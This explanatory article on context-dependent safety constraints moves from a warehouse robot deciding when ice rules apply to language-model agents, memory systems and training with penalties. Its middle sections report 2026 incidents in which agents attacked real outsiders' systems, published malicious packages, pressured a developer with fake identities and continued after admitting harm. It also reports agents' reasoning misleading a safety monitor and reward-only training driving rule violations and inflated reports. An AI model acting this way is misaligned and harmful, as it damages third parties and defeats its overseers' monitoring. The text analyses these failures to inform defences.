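Baumann and Schön's pendulum skips a test when its confidence reaches 0.8, a threshold they treat as a tuning parameter that depends on the consequences of a wrong classification. The threshold can be calculated by comparing the loss from a test, $T$, with the expected loss from a mistake. This gives $1-T/V$, where $V$ is the loss if a mistake happens. A threshold of 0.8 would suit a system in which a mistake is five times as bad as a test. For the delivery robot, a mistake is 200 times as bad, so the robot should skip the test only when it is at least 99.5% sure that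 the floor is dry.

### Where the rule breaks down

The threshold rule treats many small losses and one large loss as interchangeable, which is reasonable for dented racks. A robot that drives fast on 100 mornings, each with a 1.3% chance of ice, has a 73% chance of meeting ice at least once, but over the years the time it saves outweighs the repairs. An injury to a person is different because nothing the robot learns afterwards can undo it. If the robot slows down instead, the operator can still change that decision after getting better information.

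For irreversible harm, the operator can cap the probability itself. If the operator accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per winter of driving fast on ice near people, and the robot makes 100 such decisions, each decision can carry a risk of at most about one in a million. Starting from a 20% chance of ice, the robot would need five consecutive "dry" reports from the floor sensor, with fully independent errors. Few warehouses have five independent ways to detect ice, so the practical choice is to drive slowly whenever people are present and ice is possible.

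The probabilities also leave out any context that isn't on the robot's list. If the list contains only "dry" and "icy", a robot that rules out ice concludes that the floor is dry, even if somebody has spilled oil on it. The operator can set aside some probability for an unlisted hazard. The Chinese restaurant process described earlier does this automatically, and with a concentration of 1 it would reserve about 0.5% after 200 days. But that figure depends on the concentration, which the operator chooses and can't confirm from records of known hazards. Tomashevskiy acknowledges a similar weakness in LILAC+, whose constraints may no longer match the real danger if conditions change in a way its predictor doesn't cover.

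The estimate can also be wrong because the classifier is overconfident, a common fault according to Baumann and Schön. Suppose a classifier reports a 1% chance of ice on mornings when the true chance is 4%. The robot lifts the limit and loses 4 minutes on average, twice what it would lose by driving slowly. The operator can check the classifier by counting how often ice turned up after it reported 1%, but this takes many mornings. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 100 such mornings without ice are still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, which is above the threshold. Lowering that limit to 2% takes about 150 mornings without ice.

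A robot can guard against overconfidence by acting on the upper end of its estimate, but it then needs much more data before it can lift any constraint. Baumann and Schön tested their classifier and its margin of error on ten traffic signs. After 1,000 training images, they would have trusted it on at most one sign, because even that sign's guaranteed probability barely reached 50%. After 10,000 images, it identified three of the ten confidently and correctly.

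### Cautious alternatives and their price

When the probabilities are too unreliable for the threshold rule, the robot can enforce the constraints of every plausible context. LILAC+ does something similar by requiring each action to satisfy the limits for expected conditions, fast-changing conditions and the unspent budget together.

The budget constraint becomes stricter as the outlook gets worse. Leaving out a tiny term that prevents division by zero, the most that a step may cost is

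$$\frac{B}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R+\beta\max(0,\rho-1)}$$

where $B$ is the unspent budget, $N$ the number of remaining steps and $R$ the predicted risk. The ratio $\rho$ compares the predicted speed of change with the fastest change that the agent can handle. Tomashevskiy estimates the latter from the largest recent change after which the system recovered without using its fallback. The designer chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In calm conditions, 6 units and 12 remaining steps give the same limit of 0.5 per step as the simplest version. If the risk term and the speed term each add 0.5 to the denominator, the limit drops to 0.25, and the system forbids a step that costs 0.4.

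This caution takes extra time even when every constraint is justified. Suppose five different hazards each have a 3% chance of being present, and guarding against each one takes 2 minutes. If the robot loses 100 minutes when it misses a constraint, all five pass the threshold, so it spends 10 extra minutes guarding against them. If the hazards are independent, none of them is present 86% of the time.

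Enforcing every constraint that might apply can also leave the robot with no permissible action. Suppose it is under the automatic door and has lost the signal from the warning light. It estimates a 30% chance that the door is about to close, which would require a speed of at least 0.75 m/s, and a 10% chance of ice, which would require at most 0.5 m/s. No speed meets both requirements. If the two hazards are independent, though, they occur together only 3% of the time, and in the other 97% of cases a robot that knew its context could obey every constraint that applied.

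The robot then has to compare expected harms. If the door would cause 1,000 minutes of damage and a slide at 0.75 m/s would cause 50, the expected damage is 300 minutes if the robot stays at 0.5 m/s and 5 minutes if it speeds up, so it should speed up. Tomashevskiy does not guarantee safety in such cases, since the safety argument for LILAC+ holds only if there is at least one permissible action or a workable fallback.

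A *fallback action* is one known to be acceptably safe in every context the agent may be in. For example, the delivery robot could stop outside the bay until somebody has checked the floor. This delays the parcels, and the robot can do it only while it still has room to stop before the doorway.

Asking a person is another option, and the threshold rule puts a ceiling on what an answer is worth. Perfect information is most valuable exactly at the threshold, where keeping and lifting the limit both have an expected cost of

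$$\frac{CV}{C+V}.$$

This is always less than $C$. For eight crossings, it is 1.96 minutes, so a question that holds up the robot for 3 minutes is never worth asking when only racks are at stake. For a full day, it is about 24.5 minutes, so the robot should ask once in the morning rather than before every few crossings. People who get frequent requests may also start approving them without looking. If nobody answers, the limit should stay in force by default.

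Someone who wants a limit lifted may also make a false claim about the context. Measured error rates offer little protection against this, because a faulty sensor errs at random, whereas a dishonest person picks the moment when the error does the most damage. One defence is to let any source switch a constraint on, but only let sources that outsiders can't alter switch it off. A dishonest person can still slow the robot down with false warnings of ice.

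### Agents that took real systems for a simulation

In 2026, several language-model agents outside the laboratory acted on mistaken assumptions about their context. In these programs, a language model chooses actions, such as running commands on a computer, and reads the results. During a cybersecurity exercise, an agent may have permission to break into a practice machine. The ban on breaking into other people's systems still covers every machine outside the exercise, so the agent has to identify which machines are part of it.

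Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four failures of this kind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. In each case, a model gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

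Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. It then described them as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased, and that its own claims about the models' beliefs, which relied on that reasoning, had been too strong.

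To measure the bias, the researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. These copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In another incident, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real. It read 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a separate copy read 66% as real. Both models could recognise the evidence, but they interpreted it differently once they were committed to a task.

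The researchers also paused the recorded run of Mythos 5 at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, it did so in only about 15%, although its environment was just as real. It also admitted possible harm more often in a note described as private (27%) than in an ordinary answer (13%).

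The threshold rule offers no protection if the agent can adjust the probability to suit the action. In one exchange, Mythos 5 came nowhere near following the rule. Asked for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. At that probability, the rule justifies going ahead only if the harm to a real target would be less than 19 times the loss from stopping, which would have been an unsolved exercise. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less. In 56% of such exchanges, it withdrew its admission that harm was possible, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

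### Which evidence changed what the models did

Anthropic then edited the records of the incidents and let the models continue from the edited versions. In one edit, it added signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit notice that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, though it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those runs.

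Reminders of the permitted scope worked for a short time:

| Model turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder's text was the same each time, so the model's continued activity seems to have weakened its effect. The equivalent in the loading bay would be a robot that slows down when the ice warning sounds, then gradually speeds back up while the floor is still frozen.

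Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, but it also said in 75% that it had permission to access the system. It had identified one part of its context correctly and misjudged the part that determined whether the constraint applied. The researchers' edits had matching effects:

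| Evidence added to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
| --- | --- |
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read information. So correcting the mistaken context removed most of the harmful behaviour for Opus 4.7. But the model seldom looked for the correction on its own. In replays of key moments, it questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission, only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

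False signs that a target is fictional can make a model less likely to stop an attack. The internal research model eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, it never stopped. If an agent's restraint depends on recognising a real target, anyone who can make the target look artificial can exploit that.

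Like the robot, these agents needed a reliable way to stop safely, and some of them didn't have one. The internal research model lost access to its assigned target partway through the exercise and went looking for another. In replays, the researchers gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. The model used the command within four turns every time when the replay started where it discovered the loss, but within ten turns in 40% of runs when the replay started where it had been debating whether the internet was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but a configuration error made its command fail. It tried seven more times during the run, and it also broke into an outsider's machine.

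### When the agent knows and continues

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, investigated a related case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to see what the models could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's own incidents, where the internet access was accidental.

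The tests consisted of 122 runs with seven models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the project's developer to accept the code. The developer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

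The agent's written reasoning changed during the attack. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes it as first calling real-world harm "completely off the table" and later writing that "the consequences are genuine" while continuing the attack. But according to iTnews, the agent also seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise, even though the website was real. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that in August, AISI could not yet say to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

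The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how the October study tested whether correct information would have helped. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They then repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. When asked, the model often agreed that the attack would be harmful but went ahead anyway.

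Its errors were also one-sided. It often justified an attack by wrongly concluding that a target was simulated, but according to The Indian Express, it never made the opposite error. A model that was honestly uncertain about mixed clues should make some mistakes in both directions. This pattern suggests that the model sometimes based its conclusion about the context on the action it had chosen, when it should have done the reverse.

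These results only partly agree with Anthropic's, because an explicit notice did stop Mythos 5 from using its original route in Anthropic's replays. The placement of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put the notice in the latest result the model had received, while AISI put the correction in a summary of earlier work. This would fit with Anthropic's finding that scope reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. But this explanation is a guess, because the targets and attack stages also differed and neither organisation compared the two placements directly.

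A mistaken context therefore explains some of these failures, most clearly that of Opus 4.7, which mostly held back once the record showed that it had no permission. It doesn't explain why Mythos 5 continued after agreeing that an attack would be harmful. Improving only an agent's ability to recognise its context would prevent Opus 4.7's error but could leave Mythos 5's behaviour unchanged. Similarly, a more accurate thermometer would not slow down a robot in the loading bay that correctly reports ice but still crosses at 2 m/s because its policy gives too much weight to deliveries.

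The behaviour also varies widely between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In a separate simulation that Anthropic built to provoke such behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newer models, did so only when they had stated that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

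### Keeping the context judgement out of the agent's hands

A shield can enforce a constraint that the policy would ignore, but only if it doesn't rely on the agent's account of the context. Anthropic tested this on one of its monitors, a language model that reads the records of other models and flags dangerous actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

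Hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor can sometimes make the monitor less effective. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not identified the harm in its reasoning. A monitor could judge each record both with and without the reasoning and raise an alarm if either version looks dangerous, though this would cause more false alarms.

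The most dependable barrier requires no judgement about context. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, whatever the models concluded about their surroundings. AISI could not use that barrier because its tests needed internet access. According to iTnews, it is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls instead. In the loading bay, a separate speed governor with its own thermometer could hold the robot to 0.5 m/s on cold mornings, even if the robot's software had classified the floor as dry.

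## Context-bound rules in language-model agents

The speed governor works because the robot's driving policy can't alter its limit. A language-model agent has fewer such fixed parts. It may write many of its own rules as notes and revise them as it works. Its tendency to follow rules comes from training, which developers may later resume.

Suppose an office agent sends foreign-language documents to an outside translation service. In March a client withdraws permission for this, and in May allows it again, but only for public documents. The March ban still applies to confidential contracts, so the agent has to keep the ban but limit it to documents that aren't public.

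### Rules in notes and rules in weights

The agent can keep the ban as a sentence in a *memory store*, a collection of text outside the model. Before each task, a program picks some notes and adds them to the model's input. Training can't change the note, but in many systems the model edits its notes after each task. After a few weeks of working on public documents, the model might merge the ban and the May permission into "This client allows translation". That overwrites the ban unless the program has saved the earlier text.

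The model may also have learned in training to stay within whatever permission is in force. Further training can weaken this behaviour through forgetting if the new tasks never involve a permission. It also favours ignoring the ban if the reward counts only finished translations, because an agent that sends every document finishes more of them.

Each kind of storage depends on the other, because even a well-kept note has no effect if the model doesn't use it, and a model that follows permissions still needs a record of which one applies.

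### What repeated rewriting does to notes

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which a language model turns its past attempts into general lessons and keeps revising them. Their clearest experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to the same puzzles. When it processed all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the drop came from how the model updated its lessons.

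In a larger repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten passes. The puzzles were ones the model could solve without memory, so chance may explain part of the first drop, but it can't easily explain the much larger drop that followed.

To find the damaging step, the researchers restricted what the model could do with its notes over a longer stream of puzzles:

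| What the model could do | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Add, edit and delete notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Write no notes and read the raw records | 76.6% |

Forbidding edits while still allowing deletions raised accuracy by about 21 points. Keeping earlier notes in view also did harm, because the model repeated their mistakes in new notes. Deleting notes helped here, but it is riskier for constraints, because a model that judges notes by their recent usefulness might delete a ban that hasn't mattered for months.

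Rewriting also removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. In a simulated household, lessons from one kind of errand misled the agent on a similar errand that differed only in whether the agent had to clean the object first. In the office, rewriting could turn "translate this client's public documents" into "translate this client's documents".

Capable models still declined when they could inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The four models tested all improved at first, but after 400 steps three were no better than they had been without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 kept 8 of the 18 points it had gained.

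Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw records and summarising them only selectively. The office agent would therefore save the client's two messages, just as the warehouse operator saves the logs of the original skids. If a summary drops the word "public", the agent can write a new one from the messages.

### Conditions for use and avoidance

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscernMem, a memory system for teams of language-model agents with separate roles. Each stored rule belongs to one role and comes with a description of when to use it, when to avoid it and what effects it has had. For example, a rule for repairing code may help when the program has a bug but mislead the agent when the testing software is at fault.

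A bad result doesn't reveal whether the rule was wrong or the agent used it in the wrong situation. DiscernMem therefore replays the task twice, once with only the rule in question and once with no rules, and compares the scores:

$$\Delta = s(q;m)-s(q;\varnothing)$$

Here $s(q;m)$ is the team's score on task $q$ with rule $m$, and $s(q;\varnothing)$ is its score without any rules. If $\Delta$ is clearly negative, a language model checks whether the situation met the rule's conditions. If the conditions were not met, the system keeps the rule's wording and may add a condition under which the rule should be avoided. If they were met and the model can identify a specific fault, the system rewrites the rule. The system accepts the new version only if that version scores about as well as both the old rule and no rule, on the task that exposed the fault and on a few earlier tasks. In the main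 tests, between 80% and 94% of the rules kept their original wording.

Ignoring roles and conditions when choosing rules lowered the score from 29.15 to 27.40 on a planning benchmark and from 81.35 to 80.20 on a coding benchmark. Accepting rewrites without testing them lowered the scores slightly more, by 2.84 and 1.85 points. The differences are small, and the conditions may explain only part of the first drop because roles were removed at the same time.

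DiscernMem's procedure suits advice better than prohibitions. The system adds an exception after a single harmful use, lets exceptions override the conditions for use, and never removes them. This is cautious for advice, since the worst outcome is that a useful tip goes unused. But an exception to the ban on sending contracts lifts the ban, so a single task in which the ban lowered the team's score could permanently lift it in some cases. The method also has to replay tasks, and an agent can't safely replay sending a confidential contract to outsiders. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overly broad exceptions can't be corrected and that the method doesn't suit irreversible actions.

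### Testing a lesson where it should not apply

An agent can also test a lesson before storing it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) took lessons that agents wrote freely after finishing a task and tested each one on related tasks, tasks that only looked related, and tasks the agent could already solve. Many lessons helped with the related tasks but did harm on those that only looked related. Broad lessons without clear conditions did the most harm. After being rewritten to include an explicit condition, some harmful lessons kept their benefit and did less damage on other tasks.

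Their system, FGSE, builds this into the decision to store a lesson. Every candidate has a precondition, such as "the task asks for a round-trip flight" for a lesson about filling in both travel dates. The system applies the lesson temporarily and stores it only if

$$\hat G\ge 0.03,\qquad \hat P_{\text{fail}}\le 0.05,\qquad \hat D_{\text{reg}}\le 0.01.$$

$\hat G$ is the average gain on 8 tasks where the lesson should help. $\hat P_{\text{fail}}$ is the share of failures on 16 tasks chosen to expose overuse, and $\hat D_{\text{reg}}$ is the average loss on 16 tasks that the agent already solves. If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable group of cases, the system narrows the precondition once and tests it again.

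One failure in 16 tests for overuse is a failure rate of 6.25%, so a lesson has to pass all 16. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 16 passes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. That may be good enough for a lesson about booking flights, but not for one about confidential documents.

The tests filter out bad lessons. Without the tests for overuse, the share of harmful lessons among those stored rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Without the narrowing step, the success rate on a web-browsing benchmark fell from 39.8% to 37.1%. But the results depend on what the automatic checker can detect. A checker that measures only translation quality would approve a lesson that leads the agent to send confidential contracts to the outside service.

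### Superseding a statement without deleting it

A permission given in May doesn't have to erase a ban set in March. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe a memory in which a language model only proposes statements, each with a quote from the conversation, and fixed rules decide which to accept. An accepted statement is current until the rules accept a newer one on the same subject, and the older one stays in the store.

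In one example, a student asks for letters in German and later writes that English is fine. If the student then asks the assistant to forget the second message, the preference for German applies again. The program recalculates the preference from the remaining statements, much as de Kleer's truth maintenance system works out which conclusions hold under the current assumptions.

The fixed rules also limit what each source can establish. A chat message can change a student's preferred language but not a grade. In the office, a message from the client could change the permission, but a sentence in a document awaiting translation could not.

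However, a newer statement does not always replace an older one. If the program files both of the client's messages under "translation", the May permission supersedes the ban even for contracts. To prevent this, the designer has to treat public and confidential documents as separate subjects, which again requires defining contexts. Handschuh and colleagues support the design with one demonstration run, so nobody yet knows how often it fails.

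### Rules that appear where they do not fit

A correctly stored rule can still reach the agent at the wrong moment. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) tested this with 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support, in which the agent receives corrections while working on one company and then gets a task about another. Average compliance with the corrections was 10% without memory and 55% when the agent retrieved passages from old conversations. The best system, which reached 95%, turns each correction into a direct instruction with a trigger and adds it to the model's input when the agent reaches the point where it applies.

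Eight of the scenarios test whether the agent applies a rule only to the users and tasks it covers. Without memory, the agent scored 50% on these. Three of the four outside memory systems scored lower, at 39% to 45%. In one scenario, the agent without memory was right every time, but three of the researchers' own earlier designs scored 0% because they supplied a rule that did not apply. Vahdat and Vaezipoor conclude that a memory should add nothing when the agent already behaves correctly.

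They also found that adding a one-sentence reason to each instruction did not improve compliance and sometimes lowered it, apparently because the model evaluated the reason and then overrode the instruction. An operator can still store the evidence for a rule and give the agent only the instruction. The 95% figure probably favours their system, since the same team built the system, the benchmark and the scoring criteria.

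### Rewarding work and penalising violations

All these memory systems leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) used reinforcement learning to change the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model with about four billion of them. In the main task, the model completes jobs using its own computation and requests to an outside service. It has an allowance of requests, but the tools don't block it from making more. Extra requests produce more finished work, so the reward measures something useful.

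The training included tasks with a built-in conflict. The agent can always reach the basic goal within its allowance, but some way of exceeding the allowance earns more than any permitted strategy. Training on the task reward alone therefore favours violations. A second version of the training subtracts a penalty:

$$R(\tau)=R_{\text{task}}(\tau)-\lambda I(\tau),\qquad \lambda=1$$

Here $\tau$ is a complete run, and $I(\tau)$ is 1 if the run contains any violation and 0 otherwise. Permitted behaviour becomes the best choice when $\lambda$ exceeds the reward gap between the best violating run and the best permitted one. In one of the tasks, a permitted run can earn at most 0.87, while a run with violations earned 0.91, which the penalty lowers to −0.09. Because the penalty is the same for one violation as for ten, an agent that has already broken the limit incurs no further penalty for additional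 violations.

Shen tested whether the model had learned to follow the permission in force, using 24 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair had the same jobs, deadline and scoring, and differed only in the allowance. The model attempted each task twice, and every figure below comes from 48 attempts. The amount of work is given as a share of the maximum.

| | Before training | Task reward alone | With penalty |
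| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow allowance: completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Narrow allowance: work done | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Wide allowance: lawful use beyond the narrow limit | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Wide allowance: work done | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward alone made the model do more real work but become much less obedient, so a manager who checked only the output would have seen an improvement. In another task, where the reward was based on repair reports, the same kind of training raised the reported score while actual repair work fell from 0.926 to 0.208.

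The model trained with the penalty scored 93.8% in the third row of the table, where an agent that kept to the narrow limit everywhere would score 0%, so the penalty did more than make the model cautious. In one pair, the model made 9 requests under the narrow allowance and 17 under the wide one, which raised its work from 0.708 to 1.

The behaviour also carried over to new limits and wordings. A violation counted as profitable if it earned more than any permitted strategy could. On 24 new tasks, the model trained with the penalty committed a profitable violation in 1 of 288 restricted attempts, compared with 135 for the model trained on the task reward alone. Shen then tested a type of rule that was absent from training, in which each account had its own allowance. The model trained with the penalty broke this rule in 15 of 96 attempts, 3 of them profitably.

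When only a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict, the model was slower to learn to break the limit, but after 128 updates on the task reward alone it still committed profitable violations in 97.9% of restricted attempts. Training an agent mostly on harmless tasks can therefore still overwrite its compliance with permissions.

Violations were harder to correct afterwards than to prevent. Adding the penalty only after training on the task reward reduced violations from 44 to 34 of 48 attempts. A model trained with the penalty from the start broke the limit in 4 of 48, although the two experiments used different sets of test tasks.

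### Permissions and evidence that change during a task

Shen also tested these models on rules that change while the agent is working. The agent must publish a finished product together with a passing test report and an approval. After the product passes, its owner changes the testing rule and later the terms of approval, so the old report and approval no longer count, even though the product is still correct. In a harder version, the owner also withdraws permission to use an outside service and later grants it again for different data. The models had trained only on tasks about limited resources.

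| Completed without a violation (64 attempts) | Before training | Task reward alone | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence rules change | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| A permission also lapses and returns | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

Every model produced a complete and correct product in every attempt, so inspecting the products would have shown no difference between the models. In the first test, the two kinds of training differed by 36 points. About 14 of those points reflect the harm done by training on the task reward, and the other 22 are an improvement on the original model.

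The harder version is most like the case of the client who bans translation and then allows it for public documents. The penalty helped much less in this version, and the model still broke a rule in 44% of attempts.

In all these experiments, the instructions stated the requirements. The model had to track and obey them, but it did not have to infer a hidden context, as a robot does when it works out from a long slide that the floor is icy. In some of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, the instructions described the context wrongly, and training a model to follow the stated permission would not have corrected that error.

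The experiments also omit the most important test for overwriting, which is to continue training the model on the task reward alone after it has been trained with the penalty. This would be like spring for the robot, when nothing penalises fast driving, and the model might lose its restraint.

### Updating notes and weights together

Most of the memory studies measure task success, so a note that prevents a leak but slows the work counts as a bad one. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also measures unsafe outcomes. Its system leaves the main model unchanged, revises a set of written safety rules after every task and, less often, trains a separate guard model to judge risky steps. The training penalises the guard more for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm, because missing a constraint is treated as a worse error than applying one needlessly.

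The test was a sequence of 1,024 tasks in which the system could learn only from earlier ones:

| Version | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules and fixed guard | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Rules updated, guard fixed | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| Rules and guard both updated | 14.0% | 76.1% |

The new guard took over only after the first 512 tasks. If the last two versions did equally well until then, updating the guard cut unsafe outcomes in the second half from about 17% to about 9%.

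The system received official feedback after every task on whether the outcome was safe, but an office might learn of a leaked contract only months later, if at all. The written rules also leave out details of the tasks that led to them so that they apply more widely. The evidence behind each rule therefore needs a separate log.

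## Testing the system and retiring constraints

A log of evidence records why a rule exists, but only a test can show whether the agent will apply the rule when its context returns. The tests below go from simple to hard, and the riskier ones are best run in a simulator or on a small frozen patch with foam blocks in place of racks.

### Ice, dry floor, ice again

In the basic test, the robot runs on ice until it has learned its limit, then on a dry floor, then on ice again. On the dry floor, it must keep learning exactly as it will in service, because otherwise it has no chance to overwrite the limit. After the return to ice, the tester counts how many times the robot violates the limit before enforcing it again.

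The tester needs to compare that count with the count for a second robot that has never been on ice, crossing the same floor, because a robot that relearns quickly can look like one that remembers. If the new robot skids ten times before it slows down and the returning robot skids once, the returning robot has kept most of what it learned, but if both skid ten times, it has kept nothing useful.

Run and Ding recommend the same sequence for agents that adapt through their history. To test for over-forgetting, they remove the records of the original conditions before those conditions return, then compare the agent with one that still has the records. If the agent handles the first change well but the return badly, it has forgotten too much.

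The dry phase should begin with a sudden thaw in some runs and a slow one in others. If conditions change only a little each day, the robot may revise its winter limit when it should open a new context. Benjamins and colleagues suggested a gradual test of this kind in 2021, in which the tester slowly stiffens a simulated robot's joints, restores them, and checks whether the robot has unlearned its original gait.

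Every violation counts, even if the robot later corrects itself. In Shen's publishing tasks, an agent that published with an outdated test report could renew the report afterwards, but the violation stayed on its record.

### Pairs that differ only in context

The robot might pass the first test by slowing down for another reason, such as a heavier winter load. To rule this out, the tester repeats each crossing with the same route, load and distance to the rack, and changes only the floor. A robot that drives at 0.5 m/s on both floors is cautious but isn't using the context, while one that drives at 2 m/s on both has no working constraint.

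Run and Ding test an agent that reads its history by varying the history and keeping the current situation fixed. The agent gets one of four histories: none, records from the current conditions, the same records plus some from the old conditions, or a history that a tester has cut at the point where conditions changed. The drop in performance from adding the old records measures how easily outdated evidence misleads the agent. The old records should be convincing, such as a series of fast, successful deliveries from April, because weak evidence is too easy to ignore.

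The tester should also run each pair twice, once telling the robot its context and once letting it work out the context itself. If the robot does well only when told, the detector is at fault and the driving policy is probably sound. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested how context about the current step affects models that estimate how far a robot has got with a task. For one model, correct context cut the average error from 17.95 to 4.18. When each step's starting point came from the model's own final estimate for the previous step, the error was 16.70, so nearly all of the benefit was lost. A second model kept most of the benefit, with errors of 15.59 without context, 3.43 with correct context and 4.66 with context from its own estimates. The two models would have scored about equally in a test that gave them only correct context.

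### Wrong, ambiguous and unfamiliar contexts

The next step is to give the robot a false context on purpose. The image-classification experiment in *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (Fu, Lou and Yu, 2026) is a good model for this test. The researchers trained a system on 200 classes of pictures that arrived in groups, called tasks. To classify a picture, the system first predicts its task and uses this prediction as context. Without retraining the system, the researchers then supplied the true context, the predicted one, a random one or one that was always wrong. They repeated the random and wrong conditions five times.

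| | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often the system predicted the right context | 54% | 49% | 15% |
| Accuracy with the true context | 86.38% | 81.62% | 78.72% |
| Accuracy with the predicted context | 80.66% | 79.97% | 76.63% |
| Accuracy with a random context | 78.07% | 75.80% | 76.59% |
| Accuracy with a wrong context | 77.54% | 75.49% | 76.47% |

Giving the system a wrong context instead of the predicted one lowered accuracy by at most 4.48 percentage points. Only the context changed, so it must have caused the drop. The test needs a run with the true context, because a small drop can also mean that the system barely uses its context. With 50 tasks, the predicted context was hardly better than a wrong one, and only the result with the true context showed that the context still affected accuracy.

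The reasons for this robustness don't apply to a speed limit. The classifier can choose any of the 200 classes whatever context it receives, and it was trained with noise added to the context to prepare it for errors. With 10 and 20 tasks, it also combined its answer with one made without any context. A speed limit has no such fallback, so if the robot classifies the floor as dry, the limit is off. One classification error also doesn't affect the next case, while a robot that enters the bay too fast may have no safe action left. Finally, accuracy counts all errors equally. A drop of 4.48 points is about 45 extra errors in 1,000 cases, and if 50 of those cases were icy crossings, the extra errors could fall on 90% of the crossings.

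A test on a simulated four-legged robot in *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning* (2025) had a much worse result. While climbing steep stairs, the robot received the context for stairs going down, along with randomly chosen information about its own body. It succeeded in 1,323 of 2,000 trials, compared with 1,892 when the context was right and 1,580 for a policy that received no context. The wrong context was therefore worse than none in this test, but it was an extreme one, and everyday errors may do less damage.

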